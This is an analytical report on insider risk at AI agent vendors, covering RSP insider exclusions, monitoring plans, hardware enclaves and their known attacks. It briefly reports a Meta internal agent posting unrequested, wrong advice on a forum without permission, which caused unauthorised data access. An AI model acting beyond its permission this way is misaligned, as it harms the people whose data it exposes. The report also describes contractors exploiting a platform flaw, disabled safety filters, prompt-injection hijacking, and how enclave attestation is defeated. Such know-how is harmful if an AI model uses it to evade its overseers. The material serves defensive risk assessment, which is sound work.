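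The vendor's employees also use agents, which creates a new way for them to gain access by accident. The AI Incident Database carries a report from The Verge about an internal agent at Meta in March 2026. An engineer asked the agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and it posted an answer on a company forum without permission. The advice was wrong, and it led to employees having unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours. Meta said that no user data was mishandled, though many more people than usual could have misused the data during that time.

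An agent may reduce the danger from insiders. Replacing an outsourced support team with the inbox agent would leave criminals fewer people to bribe, but only if fewer people at the vendor could see the records than had worked on the old team. The firm would have to ask the vendor how many people have that access.

### How the deployment model changes the exposure

If the firm runs the agent on its own infrastructure, the vendor's staff lose some of these powers. The table covers the case where the firm stores its own credentials and a separate company runs the model.

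| Power | Platform-managed | Enterprise-managed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Vendor staff may reach prompts, files and memory; the model provider's staff may reach prompts | The model provider's staff may still reach prompts |
| Acting | Vendor staff may copy the stored credentials | The firm's own administrators hold the credentials |
| Changing | Vendor staff may change the system prompt, harness or log at any time | Vendor staff may hide a harmful change in an update, but the firm can test it first; the model provider's staff may change the model |

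The cloud host's staff may be a risk in both columns. Vendor staff can regain access in an enterprise-managed deployment if, for example, the firm asks them for help with a fault and sends a log file containing customers' emails.

The Context.ai incident is some evidence for this difference. The company also sold an agent platform that ran in customers' own environments, and it said the attack had not affected those installations. Forrester wrote that the attackers got into "customer environments", which seems to contradict Context.ai's statement, though Forrester may have meant the hosted service. If Context.ai is right, breaking into its servers did not give the attackers the enterprise customers' credentials, because those customers kept them elsewhere. The incident doesn't show what would have happened if someone had tampered with an update.

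Moving the agent in-house also replaces the vendor's insiders with the firm's own. A firm with no experienced administrators could have weaker controls than the vendor had.

### What the public record leaves out

None of these cases involves an employee of an agent platform deliberately stealing customers' data through it. The Rabbit and Context.ai incidents come closest, but the Rabbit employee gave keys to outsiders, and the Context.ai attacker was an outsider using stolen access. The others are analogies of varying strength:

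| Case | How close it is to an agent platform | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | An AI assistant that carries out some tasks | The hackers announced it |
| Context.ai and Vercel | An agent platform | Context.ai detected the intrusion; Vercel's information revealed the token theft |
| Grok | A chatbot whose prompt works in a similar way | Users saw the replies |
| Claude Mythos Preview | A model that agents could use, but with no customer data involved | A source told Bloomberg |
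| Ring | An analogy: staff access to private recordings | A co-worker reported it |
| Coinbase | An analogy: support staff with access to records | The company's monitoring, by its own account |
| Meta's private images | An analogy: an engineer who allegedly bypassed checks | Meta found it |

The analogies help explain motives and weak controls, because engineers and support workers face similar temptations whatever the product. They are much less useful for estimating how often misuse occurs on agent platforms. The list is also biased towards cases that somebody noticed, so Coinbase looks worse than a company that never checks its logs, even though Coinbase's monitoring may be better.

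A simple formula shows how much could be missing:

public cases = actual cases × share detected × share of those made public

Outsiders can't infer the amount of misuse from the number of public cases, because they don't know what share vendors detect or what share of detected cases become public. As an invented example, suppose vendors detect half of all misuse and a fifth of detected cases become public. Ten public cases would then mean 100 actual ones. If vendors detected only 5%, the same ten would mean 1,000. Even a vendor may not know its own detection rate. The FTC alleges that Ring can't tell how many times its staff misused customers' videos, because it had no basic monitoring of that access before February 2019.

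The firm therefore can't rely much on a vendor's statement that it knows of no misuse, unless the vendor also explains what it logs and who checks the logs. Accusations can be just as hard to assess. Bloomberg's *US Has Investigated Claims WhatsApp Chats Aren’t Private* (2026) reported that US agents had examined claims by former contractors that Meta staff could read WhatsApp messages. Meta says the messages are private and encrypted. WhatsApp users have no simple way to check who is right, and the firm would have the same difficulty if a former contractor made such a claim about its vendor.

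## How have AI companies drawn the line around insiders?

The best-documented case of an AI company declaring insider risk out of scope concerns model theft rather than misuse of customers' data. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded some insiders from the threats covered by a standard for protecting its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the company's safeguards.

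The standard makes no promise about the inbox agent's emails or credentials. The case is still useful to the firm because a machine that runs a model holds the weights and customers' prompts in its memory, so some of the same people could reach both. The dispute that followed also showed how much a promise about insiders depends on who counts as one. Anthropic's reasons for the exclusion don't apply to the agent's emails or credentials, because they depend on how a stolen model could cause a catastrophe.

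### Who the standard covers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under version 2.2, more dangerous models need a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Its security half requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and it lists the attackers:

| In scope | Out of scope |
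|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime and terrorist groups | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks on unknown flaws |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | State programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example by compromising an insider |
| Corporate espionage teams | |
| Internal employees who pose a "basic" insider risk | "Sophisticated" insiders and insiders working for a state |

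A basic insider has no access to systems that process model weights, while a sophisticated insider has standing access or can request temporary access.

"Sophisticated" therefore refers to a person's access, not their skill. A new engineer who could request an hour's access to fix a fault would be a sophisticated insider, even if they never requested it, while an expert hacker in the marketing department would be a basic one. The standard covers employees who would have to break in, but excludes those who already have access or can request it. If the inbox agent's vendor applied the same distinction to customer data, its promise would not cover the on-call engineer in the firm's entry.

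### Why Anthropic left them out

Until version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision to a footnote, but it meant the standard no longer covered an engineer with access who stole the weights for money or out of anger.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasons. For chemical and biological weapons, the company worries most about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thinks this is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats those safeguards, than from theft. It adds that few employees could steal a model, so insiders don't change the risk much. For automated AI research, its main concern was that a model might sabotage work inside the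 company, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

The argument about weapons works only if the thief keeps the copy or shares it with a few people. An employee who published the weights would give many people an unguarded model at once. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak in its own service, but it couldn't fix a stolen copy. Few employees are able to steal the weights, which makes theft less likely but doesn't limit the harm from a single theft. The exclusion may still be reasonable, but that depends on how likely an insider is to steal and spread the weights, and the changelog includes no estimate of that.

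None of this reasoning would justify a similar exclusion for customer data, where one engineer can do the harm by reading one email.

### Defences without a promise

Anthropic continued to defend against the insiders it had excluded. It introduced the ASL-3 protections the same month, when it released Claude Opus 4. It described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights, and said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

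Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes some of these controls in more detail. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and only company-managed devices can reach systems containing weights. The report still defines sophisticated insiders the same way.

These controls would hinder an engineer who already has access. The exclusion means only that Anthropic hasn't promised the controls will be enough. A customer who reads "out of scope" in a vendor's threat model should ask which controls exist anyway, and whether the vendor would tell anyone if it removed them.

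One of Anthropic's controls works much better for weights than for customer records. The company limits how fast data can leave the environments where it keeps the weights, which are very large files:

time to copy = size of the data ÷ permitted rate

At a hypothetical transfer limit of one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte of weights would take about 11.6 days, which gives security staff time to notice. But copying the records of 200,000 customers, at five kilobytes each, would take only about 17 minutes.

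### Are a cloud host's staff insiders?

Anthropic's models also run in data centres that belong to other companies. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that this put Anthropic in breach of its own policy. The argument has four steps:

1. The policy promises protection against corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams at the companies that host Claude.
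2. Claude's weights are in many Amazon and Google data centres, and Microsoft had just become a host too.
3. If a senior executive at a host backed the theft, its espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights, because ordinary data centres lack most of the protections that Anthropic itself has recommended against physical attacks.

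Habryka didn't think such a theft was likely. He estimated about a 6% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, and about a 50% chance that at least one of them had a team capable of it. He also didn't regard Anthropic's choice as especially reckless, but objected that a policy should mean what it appears to promise.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the ASL-3 protections apply without exception everywhere the company deploys its models, including the cloud. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern. The two replies are compatible if Anthropic applies the standard, including its exclusions, to the companies that host its models. But then the first reply doesn't settle whether the protections are meant to protect against a host's own executives.

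Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said that the May change put the scenario out of scope. Karnofsky doubted that any of the hosts had a team for stealing from its partners, or that executives would approve such a theft at current levels of AI capability. Karnofsky cited the US cybersecurity agency CISA on the definition of an insider, and argued that people with authorised access form a natural category, whoever employs them, because they are hard to defend against for similar reasons and a company already has an interest in vetting them and keeping their number small.

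Habryka had asked between five and fifteen people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and found Karnofsky's reading unusual. The policy's wording supports Habryka. The footnote that defines the two kinds of insider is attached to the words "internal employees", and a separate clause requires Anthropic to document how it meets the standard in a partner's environment. If the partner's staff were already insiders, it would be odd to leave them to that clause. Karnofsky's broader use of the word is common in security, though, and it suits a customer's threat model better, because leaked emails harm the customer whichever company employed the person responsible.

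### How the definition changes the number of people

The broad definition has a cost when a company uses it to exclude people from a promise. Each reading leaves out a different number:

| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | Estimate of how many people the standard excludes |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff with access to systems that process weights | 50–100, the size Habryka expected from reading the policy |
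| Anyone, at any company, with access to those systems | 2,000–3,000, according to Habryka |
| Anyone, at any company, with authorised access to the weights themselves | Hundreds or perhaps only tens, according to Habryka; mostly Anthropic's own people, according to Karnofsky |

These numbers are guesses by people who couldn't see the access lists or didn't give exact figures. Still, the second reading excludes at least 20 times as many people as the first. With the previous section's invented 0.1% yearly chance of misuse per person, the chance that at least one person attempts it in a year rises from about 5–10% to about 86–95%. Many of the extra people would be unlikely to succeed, because working near a server doesn't by itself let someone read its memory.

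Karnofsky made this point and adopted the third reading. He had associated the term "sophisticated insiders" with people who have authorised access to the weights, and he wasn't sure why the policy referred to systems that process them. On that reading, a technician at Amazon who can touch the machine but has no permission to open the weights remains in scope. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, though he had not followed all the details of how it vetted its partners.

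This turned a disagreement about words into one about facts. If a host's staff are in scope, Anthropic has kept its promise only if those staff can't easily extract the weights. A commenter on Habryka's post argued that they can't, because Amazon's servers have no administrator account that can open customer data. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. Outsiders couldn't settle the question because Anthropic did not publish the details of its arrangements with its hosts.

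Another commenter raised a problem with even the narrowest reading. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, as happened in the Context.ai attack. If the standard doesn't require defences that would stop an engineer with access, it is hard to see how it can require strong protection against a criminal group using that engineer's login. Some controls, such as refusing logins from unknown devices, work only against outsiders, but a criminal who controls the engineer's laptop may get past them.

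### The 2026 policy starts from the other end

Karnofsky said in the exchange that the next version of the policy should clarify or revise this part, and he doubted that so much specific detail was a good idea. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3.0. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions tied each level of capability to required protections, and that the first included a commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic now considers fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models and prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue convincingly about its safety.

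Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, says much more about powerful insiders. The relevant part applies when AI can automate research in important fields. Anthropic would consider that threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation was a plausible cause that seemed likely to speed progress up further.

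At that point, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. These insiders include contractors, the most privileged engineers and the chief executive. The developer would have to account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, and for insiders who change a model without permission.

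The new recommendation deliberately includes the people with the most access, whom the earlier standard excluded. It applies to more capable models, so the two don't directly contradict each other. As AI takes over more of the work, one person who controls it could do what once required many colleagues, some of whom might have refused.

Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendation if other companies don't. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. But it commits to delaying its work in some situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model and it can't yet show that catastrophic risk is contained. Otherwise, Anthropic thinks the industry should meet the recommended standard, but keeps it separate from its own plan.

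### Limiting an insider and watching one

The company's own plan for insiders relies mainly on observation:

| | Recommendation for the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Intended result | Even the most privileged insider gets no significant help in causing a catastrophe | The company can see and investigate worrying behaviour |
| Means | An internal usage policy, with separation of access, other controls, monitoring or a mixture | Central logs of all critical AI development, which AI analyses for security threats and concerning behaviour |
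| Commitment | None unless certain conditions about competitors hold | A public goal, which Anthropic can revise |

Anthropic calls the planned state "eyes on everything". The plan also covers AI systems that act inside a company with staff-level access, because they can pose an insider risk themselves.

A limit, such as requiring two colleagues to approve every transfer of weights, stops an engineer from sending them out alone. With only a log, the company finds out after the transfer, which is too late, as it is when an engineer has already read an email. A log is more useful against someone who is slowly corrupting a model during months of training.

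The industry recommendation only partly settles this choice, because it allows monitoring to replace some restrictions on insiders. Monitoring is hardest to rely on when an alert concerns the chief executive. An analyst who reports to the chief executive may hesitate to investigate, and a chief executive could order changes to the logging system. A credible plan would therefore send such alerts to someone the chief executive can't dismiss or overrule. The policy has channels for staff to report breaches. If a report concerns the officer in charge of the policy, the recipients must include a board member, but the policy doesn't set out a similar rule for reports about the chief executive.

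Restricting information inside a company reduces the number of people who could leak it, but also leaves fewer people able to notice a mistake or object to a decision. Until July, Anthropic's policy gave all regular staff the complete versions of its risk reports. Now it requires the company to share the complete versions with at least 200 employees, while other staff receive versions with a few passages removed. Anthropic says some information is sensitive enough to justify this, especially as the company grows.

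As of 19 October 2026, "eyes on everything" was still a goal, with a target date of 1 January 2027. Anthropic (2026) also says that AI systems might plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If the monitoring is delayed by a few months, the company could therefore have such systems before the monitoring is in place. The rud.is security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that after-the-fact monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters.

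Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a prototype of how the company's work would run under extreme security, including networks cut off from the outside. Anthropic has begun putting some of the necessary controls into its live systems, but it postponed work on physical security for the prototype. In October, it added data-centre security to its goals because it is building more data centres of its own. Moving models there would make Anthropic less dependent on other hosts' staff, but would give it more insiders to manage.

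A second prototype checks that a model's output came from a particular set of weights. A similar check that the vendor's staff couldn't alter could help the inbox agent's owner detect an insider who had secretly replaced the model, but it wouldn't prevent or detect an engineer reading the emails.

### Fifty thousand people outside the line

A threat model that focuses on access to weights can miss people with other kinds of unusual access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports a case Anthropic disclosed in August. About 50,000 people wrote to the company's models and judged the answers on its human feedback platforms. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on this traffic.

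The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which turned off both the filters and the logging. Outside suppliers had vetted the contractors, and many of those suppliers lacked adequate screening. Anthropic acknowledged that someone seeking help with a weapon could probably have found a job at one of them.

Anthropic later had a model search every message people sent in that period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the model's safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring about what happened, though staff relied on a model to choose which conversations to read.

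These contractors didn't need access to the weights to use a model without its usual safeguards. Anthropic's February risk report did not list the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and the company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. The definition of a sophisticated insider would not have identified this risk, since it covers only access to systems that process weights.

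In another failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview. The route stayed open for several weeks until someone outside the company tipped off Anthropic, which then contained the problem within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data. This may be the Discord case described in the previous section, which also came to light in April.

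The firm with the inbox agent should therefore ask its vendor how many people, including suppliers' staff, have access to each asset.

### RAND's levels and the other companies

The research organisation RAND offers a scale that companies can share. Its 2024 report on securing model weights defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers |
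|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state cyber organisations in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state organisations in their highest-priority operations |

Despite the similar names, Anthropic's ASL-3 leaves out insiders with access, whereas RAND's SL3 includes insider threats. For automated AI research, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. Anthropic lists malicious insiders separately in that recommendation, which is sensible because a system could keep out a foreign intelligence service and still give its own administrators too much freedom.

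Google DeepMind's 2025 framework matched dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels, with SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that automate it. It therefore adopted RAND's treatment of insiders without defining them separately. Under its own 2025 framework, Meta planned to restrict a high-risk model to a core research team and a critical-risk model to a small number of experts. This reduces the number of insiders but doesn't specify what the remaining ones can do.

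xAI aimed to prevent a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its models. A dishonest engineer could fit that description, but stopping an outsider is a different task from stopping someone with a valid login. OpenAI required stronger security controls once a model reached a high level of capability, an approach that depends on which insiders those controls can withstand.

Companies revise these frameworks often, so the 2025 wording indicates their approaches but doesn't prove what defences they have now. Anthropic's footnote was unusual in specifying which insiders its promise excluded. This made it easier to accuse Anthropic of breaking its policy than to accuse a company with a vaguer one. For a customer comparing vendors, the absence of a stated exclusion isn't evidence of better protection.

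## Can the vendor insider be removed by design?

Design can't completely remove the risk from a vendor insider, and it removes less of it for an agent than for a chatbot. Apple, Google and Meta have each built a service that answers AI queries while trying to keep the company's own administrators from reading them. Independent audits of Google's and Meta's services suggest that a single dishonest administrator would now find it very hard to read the queries. But users still have to trust the people who make the chips, release the software or can physically reach the machines. An agent also has credentials, a memory and ways to contact the outside world, and each can give an insider a route of attack that a single query doesn't.

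A vendor insider can read what customers entrust to the agent, act with customers' credentials, and change the agent itself. Each defence may block some of these powers. Weaker defences restrict or record the insider's access, stronger ones withhold the data, and the strongest try to keep the operator out of its own machines.

### Restricting and recording access

Under two-person approval, an engineer can't open live data until a colleague agrees. Suppose again that each of 50 engineers has a 0.1% yearly chance of turning dishonest. The chance that at least one does is about 5%, but the chance that at least two do, and can approve each other's requests, is about 0.12%. The lower figure assumes honest colleagues refuse every bad request. If they approve half of them, the chance of misuse is still about 2.5%, so the rule helps little unless approvers check the requests.

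Time-limited access expires after a set period, such as an hour. An engineer who needs live data for 20 hours a year then has access for roughly those hours instead of all 8,760, so a stolen login usually gives a thief no access to live data. The limit protects less against the engineer, who can read many emails in an hour.

Some vendors also ask the customer to approve each support session. The firm with the inbox agent could refuse a request it didn't expect, but during an outage it would probably approve anything that might get the agent working again. The vendor also runs the approval software, so an administrator with deep enough access may be able to bypass it. Such an administrator may also be able to bypass the access logs shown to the customer, and those logs only record a disclosure after it has happened.

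Vendors usually say they need privileged access to repair a live service, but Google and Meta have found ways to do much of that work without it. Google's Private AI Compute runs phone requests on Google's servers. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), an audit by the security firm NCC Group, describes two sets of rules for the system's administrators. Broad repair commands work only while a machine is starting up from a fresh installation, and stricter rules apply once it handles users' data. The auditors found the rules appropriate but didn't test how the machines enforce them.

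Meta's Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp, such as message summaries. According to Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026), engineers can't log in to the live virtual machines that process messages. They rely on a small set of diagnostic commands and on log lines that Meta has approved in advance. If Meta can run a service for WhatsApp this way, customers of other vendors can reasonably ask why repairs require anyone to read their data.

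### Withholding the data

An insider can't read data the vendor doesn't have. If the firm receives 200 emails a day and the vendor keeps them for 90 days, an engineer can reach 18,000 emails at any time. If the platform deletes each email once the draft is ready, the engineer can reach only the few still being processed. But deletion doesn't protect a stored email credential, which an insider could use to open the mailbox.

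Customer-held keys protect data that the platform has to store. The vendor keeps an encrypted copy, and the platform sends a request to the customer's key service to decrypt it whenever the agent needs it. The customer can see each request and can revoke the vendor's access. A vendor engineer can't read the data from the disks or backups, but it is still readable in the machine's memory while the model works on it.

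Fully homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting it. Anderson and colleagues rule it out because a modern AI model needs millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks the method can handle, such as producing a digital signature. They also consider it infeasible to split the work among several companies so that none of them sees the text.

If the firm hosts both the model and the platform itself, a vendor insider loses most routes into the system but could still send a harmful update. The firm also has to pay for the machines and trust its own administrators.

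### How attestation works

Confidential computing tries to protect data while a computer is processing it. The processor encrypts the memory of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. The hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, can shut down the protected machine but isn't supposed to be able to read its memory. Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment, or enclave.

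Encryption alone wouldn't help if an engineer could put different software inside. Before a user's device sends anything, it therefore needs evidence of what is running there. Remote attestation provides that evidence. In Meta's system, which uses AMD processors, it works roughly like this:

1. As the virtual machine starts, a security processor inside the AMD chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it is about to run. Each layer of software then checks the next one before loading it.
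2. The user's phone asks to connect and sends a random number.
3. Software inside the enclave creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The private key stays inside.
4. The chip signs a report that ties together the software's fingerprint, the public key and the phone's random number. The signing key is unique to that chip.
5. The phone checks that the signature traces back to AMD, that the random number is its own, and that the chip's firmware is recent enough.
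6. The phone checks that Cloudflare, an outside company, has recorded the software's fingerprint in a log, and that the release has not expired or been withdrawn.
7. Only then does the phone send the messages, encrypted so that only software inside the enclave can read them.

Suppose an engineer at Meta adds code that copies every message to another server. The software's fingerprint changes, so the phone refuses to connect. If the engineer also gets the altered version into the log, the phone accepts it, but the log gives researchers an outside record to investigate. The system therefore makes secret changes difficult, but it can't show that the approved software is harmless. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, likewise says that the chip protects the environment, "not the program running inside it".

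Meta also writes the WhatsApp app that performs these checks, so a harmful app update could skip them. A firm that uses an agent could avoid this problem by getting its checking software from someone other than the vendor.

### How Apple and Google divide the trust

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that its devices can't handle alone. The original design, described in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, rules out any privileged interface that would let Apple's reliability staff bypass the privacy protections.

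In 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centres for its most demanding work, including what it calls "agentic tool-use". That makes it the closest of the three services to an agent platform. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple's devices will trust only software that Apple has approved, even though Google hosts the machines. As a result, no Apple engineer or Google technician normally has both control of the software and physical access to the hardware. The engineer might still do harm alone through a bad release, or the technician through a physical attack.

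Apple also keeps a permanent list of every Google machine in the service. For components that could leak users' data if compromised, it requires attestation through security hardware from at least two independent makers. It promised to publish all the software and give researchers access to live machines in a research mode. The full set of protections was to arrive gradually during a summer preview. The announcement doesn't explain where the service would keep the credentials for an agent's tools.

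In Google's design, a central internal system, rather than the user's phone, checks the attestation of Google's servers and issues the token that a server needs before it can decrypt users' requests. Anderson and colleagues conclude that a rogue administrator should not be able to obtain private data, even with control of the hypervisors on any number of servers. Google "as a whole organization" still could, for instance by making that system approve altered software. The auditors consider this unavoidable because Google also designs and builds the chips that run the model.

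The lone administrator is the right adversary to consider in a risk entry about a vendor insider. But the result doesn't show that the firm is protected from the vendor itself, or from executives who can direct several teams at once.

### What the auditors found

Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits, assumed an attacker inside Meta with physical access to the machines, though they didn't try any physical attacks. They found 28 issues. Here is what Meta had done about them by August 2025:

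| Severity | Fixed | Partly fixed | Not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Informational | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a high-severity flaw in which some settings were loaded after the chip had fingerprinted the system. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to run other code inside the enclave, and the attestation would still have looked valid. Another flaw was that the chip's signed report did not include the phone's random number, so an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have saved its attestation and keys, then posed as a genuine server indefinitely. Meta fixed both flaws before launch.

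Trail of Bits writes that Meta has patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. This is a little generous, because the audit lists two high-severity issues as only partly fixed. One concerns how users know that a chip belongs to Meta. The other is that outsiders can't rebuild the software from its source code to check that the fingerprint matches. They can inspect the released files instead, but this is slower and makes hidden behaviour easier to miss.

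Meta gave a written reason for each issue it left open. For example, an outside observer can see the length of a model's answer. Meta replied that exploiting this would take a sophisticated attack and reveal little about unidentified users. The system also depends on Cloudflare to run the log honestly. Meta replied that an attack would require two companies to cooperate, and that future versions would use cryptographic checks. The October 2026 white paper still describes a simple log that a third party maintains.

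In one partly fixed case, Meta kept a version of the encryption library OpenSSL with a known minor flaw because the newest version slowed the system significantly and Meta knew of no practical way to exploit the flaw. That is a sensible reason to accept the risk, but Meta's replies, like the threat models earlier in this report, include no owners or expiry dates. The audit's summary also counts the issue of incomplete fingerprints for files that Meta keeps private as resolved, while its detailed review lists the issue as unresolved.

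The audit of Google's service produced 11 findings, three rated medium, four low and four informational. All 11 are marked "Reported", although Google said it was working on fixes. The finding most relevant to insiders is that they might work out who sent a request, which Google hides, by comparing when a phone asks for permission to connect with when a request arrives. Anderson and colleagues call timing attacks the most prominent risk to users' privacy, partly because a lone insider could in principle carry one out and would probably escape detection. Google replied that traffic from many simultaneous users makes the comparison difficult.

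As of November 2025, outside auditors could verify Google's components only with access that Google granted. Google's technical brief on the service calls the audit a foundational step towards deeper independent checks. Similar evidence from a firm's own vendor would be expensive, because these audits take a lot of skilled labor. The Google audit took 100 person-days, and the Meta audit took 12 engineer-weeks plus five engineer-days to review the fixes.

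### Physical attacks on secure processors

In 2025, researchers showed that someone who attaches a device to a running server's memory can extract secrets from an enclave. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two of these attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, to the same weakness. The chips always encrypt the same data at the same memory address the same way, so patterns survive the encryption. Fixing this requires changing the hardware, and *TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic to wait for that.

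SecurityWeek reported that TEE.fail works against the latest protections from Intel and AMD and also undermines attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research, but said software countermeasures would probably be expensive.

AMD and Intel had already excluded such physical attacks from their threat models. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that these attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same position in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. But its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* offers updates, released in December 2025, against another physical attack that AMD also considers out of scope. A company that calls an attack "out of scope" makes no promise to defend against it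 but may still do so, as with the insiders whom Anthropic excluded from its security standard.

The exclusion is a bigger problem for insider risk than for outside attacks, because data-centre technicians work near running servers every day and outsiders rarely get close to one. The *AMD SEV-SNP* primer notes that a cloud company usually both owns the hardware and runs the hypervisor, so customers have to trust it as the hardware owner while distrusting it as the hypervisor operator. *TEE Anchor* correctly points out that tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack, but the operator itself controls the guards and locks.

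Guarding the building also isn't enough if customers can't tell which chips are inside, because an attacker could compromise a genuine chip elsewhere and use its secrets to pose as one of the vendor's servers. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised chips, and Apple's list of machines serves a similar purpose. Hess and colleagues still count Meta's fix as partial because Meta records the chip it finds when it first enrols a server, which doesn't prove that nobody tampered with the chip earlier. They recommend custody records for every processor and seals that reveal physical tampering.

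Some attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on the secret behind attestation in one generation of AMD servers. Tom's Hardware reported a separate flaw that let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestations. AMD's *SNPeek* also treats some information leaks to a malicious hypervisor as known and out of scope, though AMD has added related protections to newer processors.

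Meta acknowledges a physical weakness of its own, which is that the connection between its Nvidia chips is unencrypted when several work together. For protection, Meta relies partly on the connection's speed and on the lack of commercial equipment for intercepting it. Meta should review the risk if such equipment goes on sale.

Even so, confidential computing can greatly reduce the number of people who could do harm. Suppose 500 people could read customers' data before, and only 20 can touch the machines afterwards. With the same 0.1% yearly chance per person, the chance of at least one attempt falls from about 39% to about 2%. Attacking the machines also takes rare skills, whereas an engineer with ordinary access only has to open a file. An insider's score under MATRA, the scoring method applied earlier, could therefore fall below the minimum of 6.

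### Which powers each defence blocks

The last column lists the people who could still defeat the defence.

| Defence | Reading | Acting | Changing | Who must still be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | Harder for one person | Harder for one person | Harder for one person | Approvers, and whoever runs the approval system |
| Time-limited access | Possible for fewer hours | Possible for fewer hours | Possible for fewer hours | The engineer during those hours |
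| Customer approval of support access | Blocks unapproved support sessions | Only if it covers stored credentials | No | Administrators who can bypass it |
| Access logs shown to the customer | Deters | Deters | Deters, if the log covers changes | Whoever controls the logging |
| No retention | Blocks access to past data | No | No | Anyone who can read live data |
| Customer-held keys | Blocks access to stored data | Protects credentials only while locked | No | Anyone who can read live memory |
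| Self-hosting, including the model | Blocks direct access | Blocks direct access | Only if the firm catches harmful updates | The firm's administrators, and whoever writes the updates |
| Confidential computing with attestation and public logs | Blocks ordinary administrators | Blocks them if credentials stay inside | Makes secret changes difficult | Chip makers, people with physical access, those who write and approve the software, and the log's operator |

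Only the designs in the last two rows come close to removing the insider threat. Both still leave someone who can release harmful software, so the firm should classify the threat as reduced.

### Why an agent is harder to protect than a query

WhatsApp's summary feature processes a batch of messages, returns text and keeps nothing. The inbox agent needs live credentials, and protecting those credentials from the agent is a different problem from protecting them from the vendor.

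Anthropic's Claude Cowork runs its remote sessions in a temporary sandbox on infrastructure that Anthropic manages. Clinton explains that the credentials for a customer's other services never enter the sandbox. When the agent calls a service, a proxy adds the real credential to the outgoing request. The agent never has the credential, so an attacker who takes over the agent through prompt injection can't steal it.

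This is a good defence against a hijacked agent, but the vendor operates the proxy, so an insider with enough access to it might be able to copy the credentials or make requests with them. Another proxy limits which outside addresses the sandbox can contact, but it too restricts only the agent and not the people who run it. Cowork also lets a customer disable all connectors at once, but that would not revoke a credential someone had already copied.

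OpenAI advises companies to give agents short-lived credentials that work only for one task and one service, so a stolen copy soon becomes useless. An insider at the service that issues the credentials could still create a new one.

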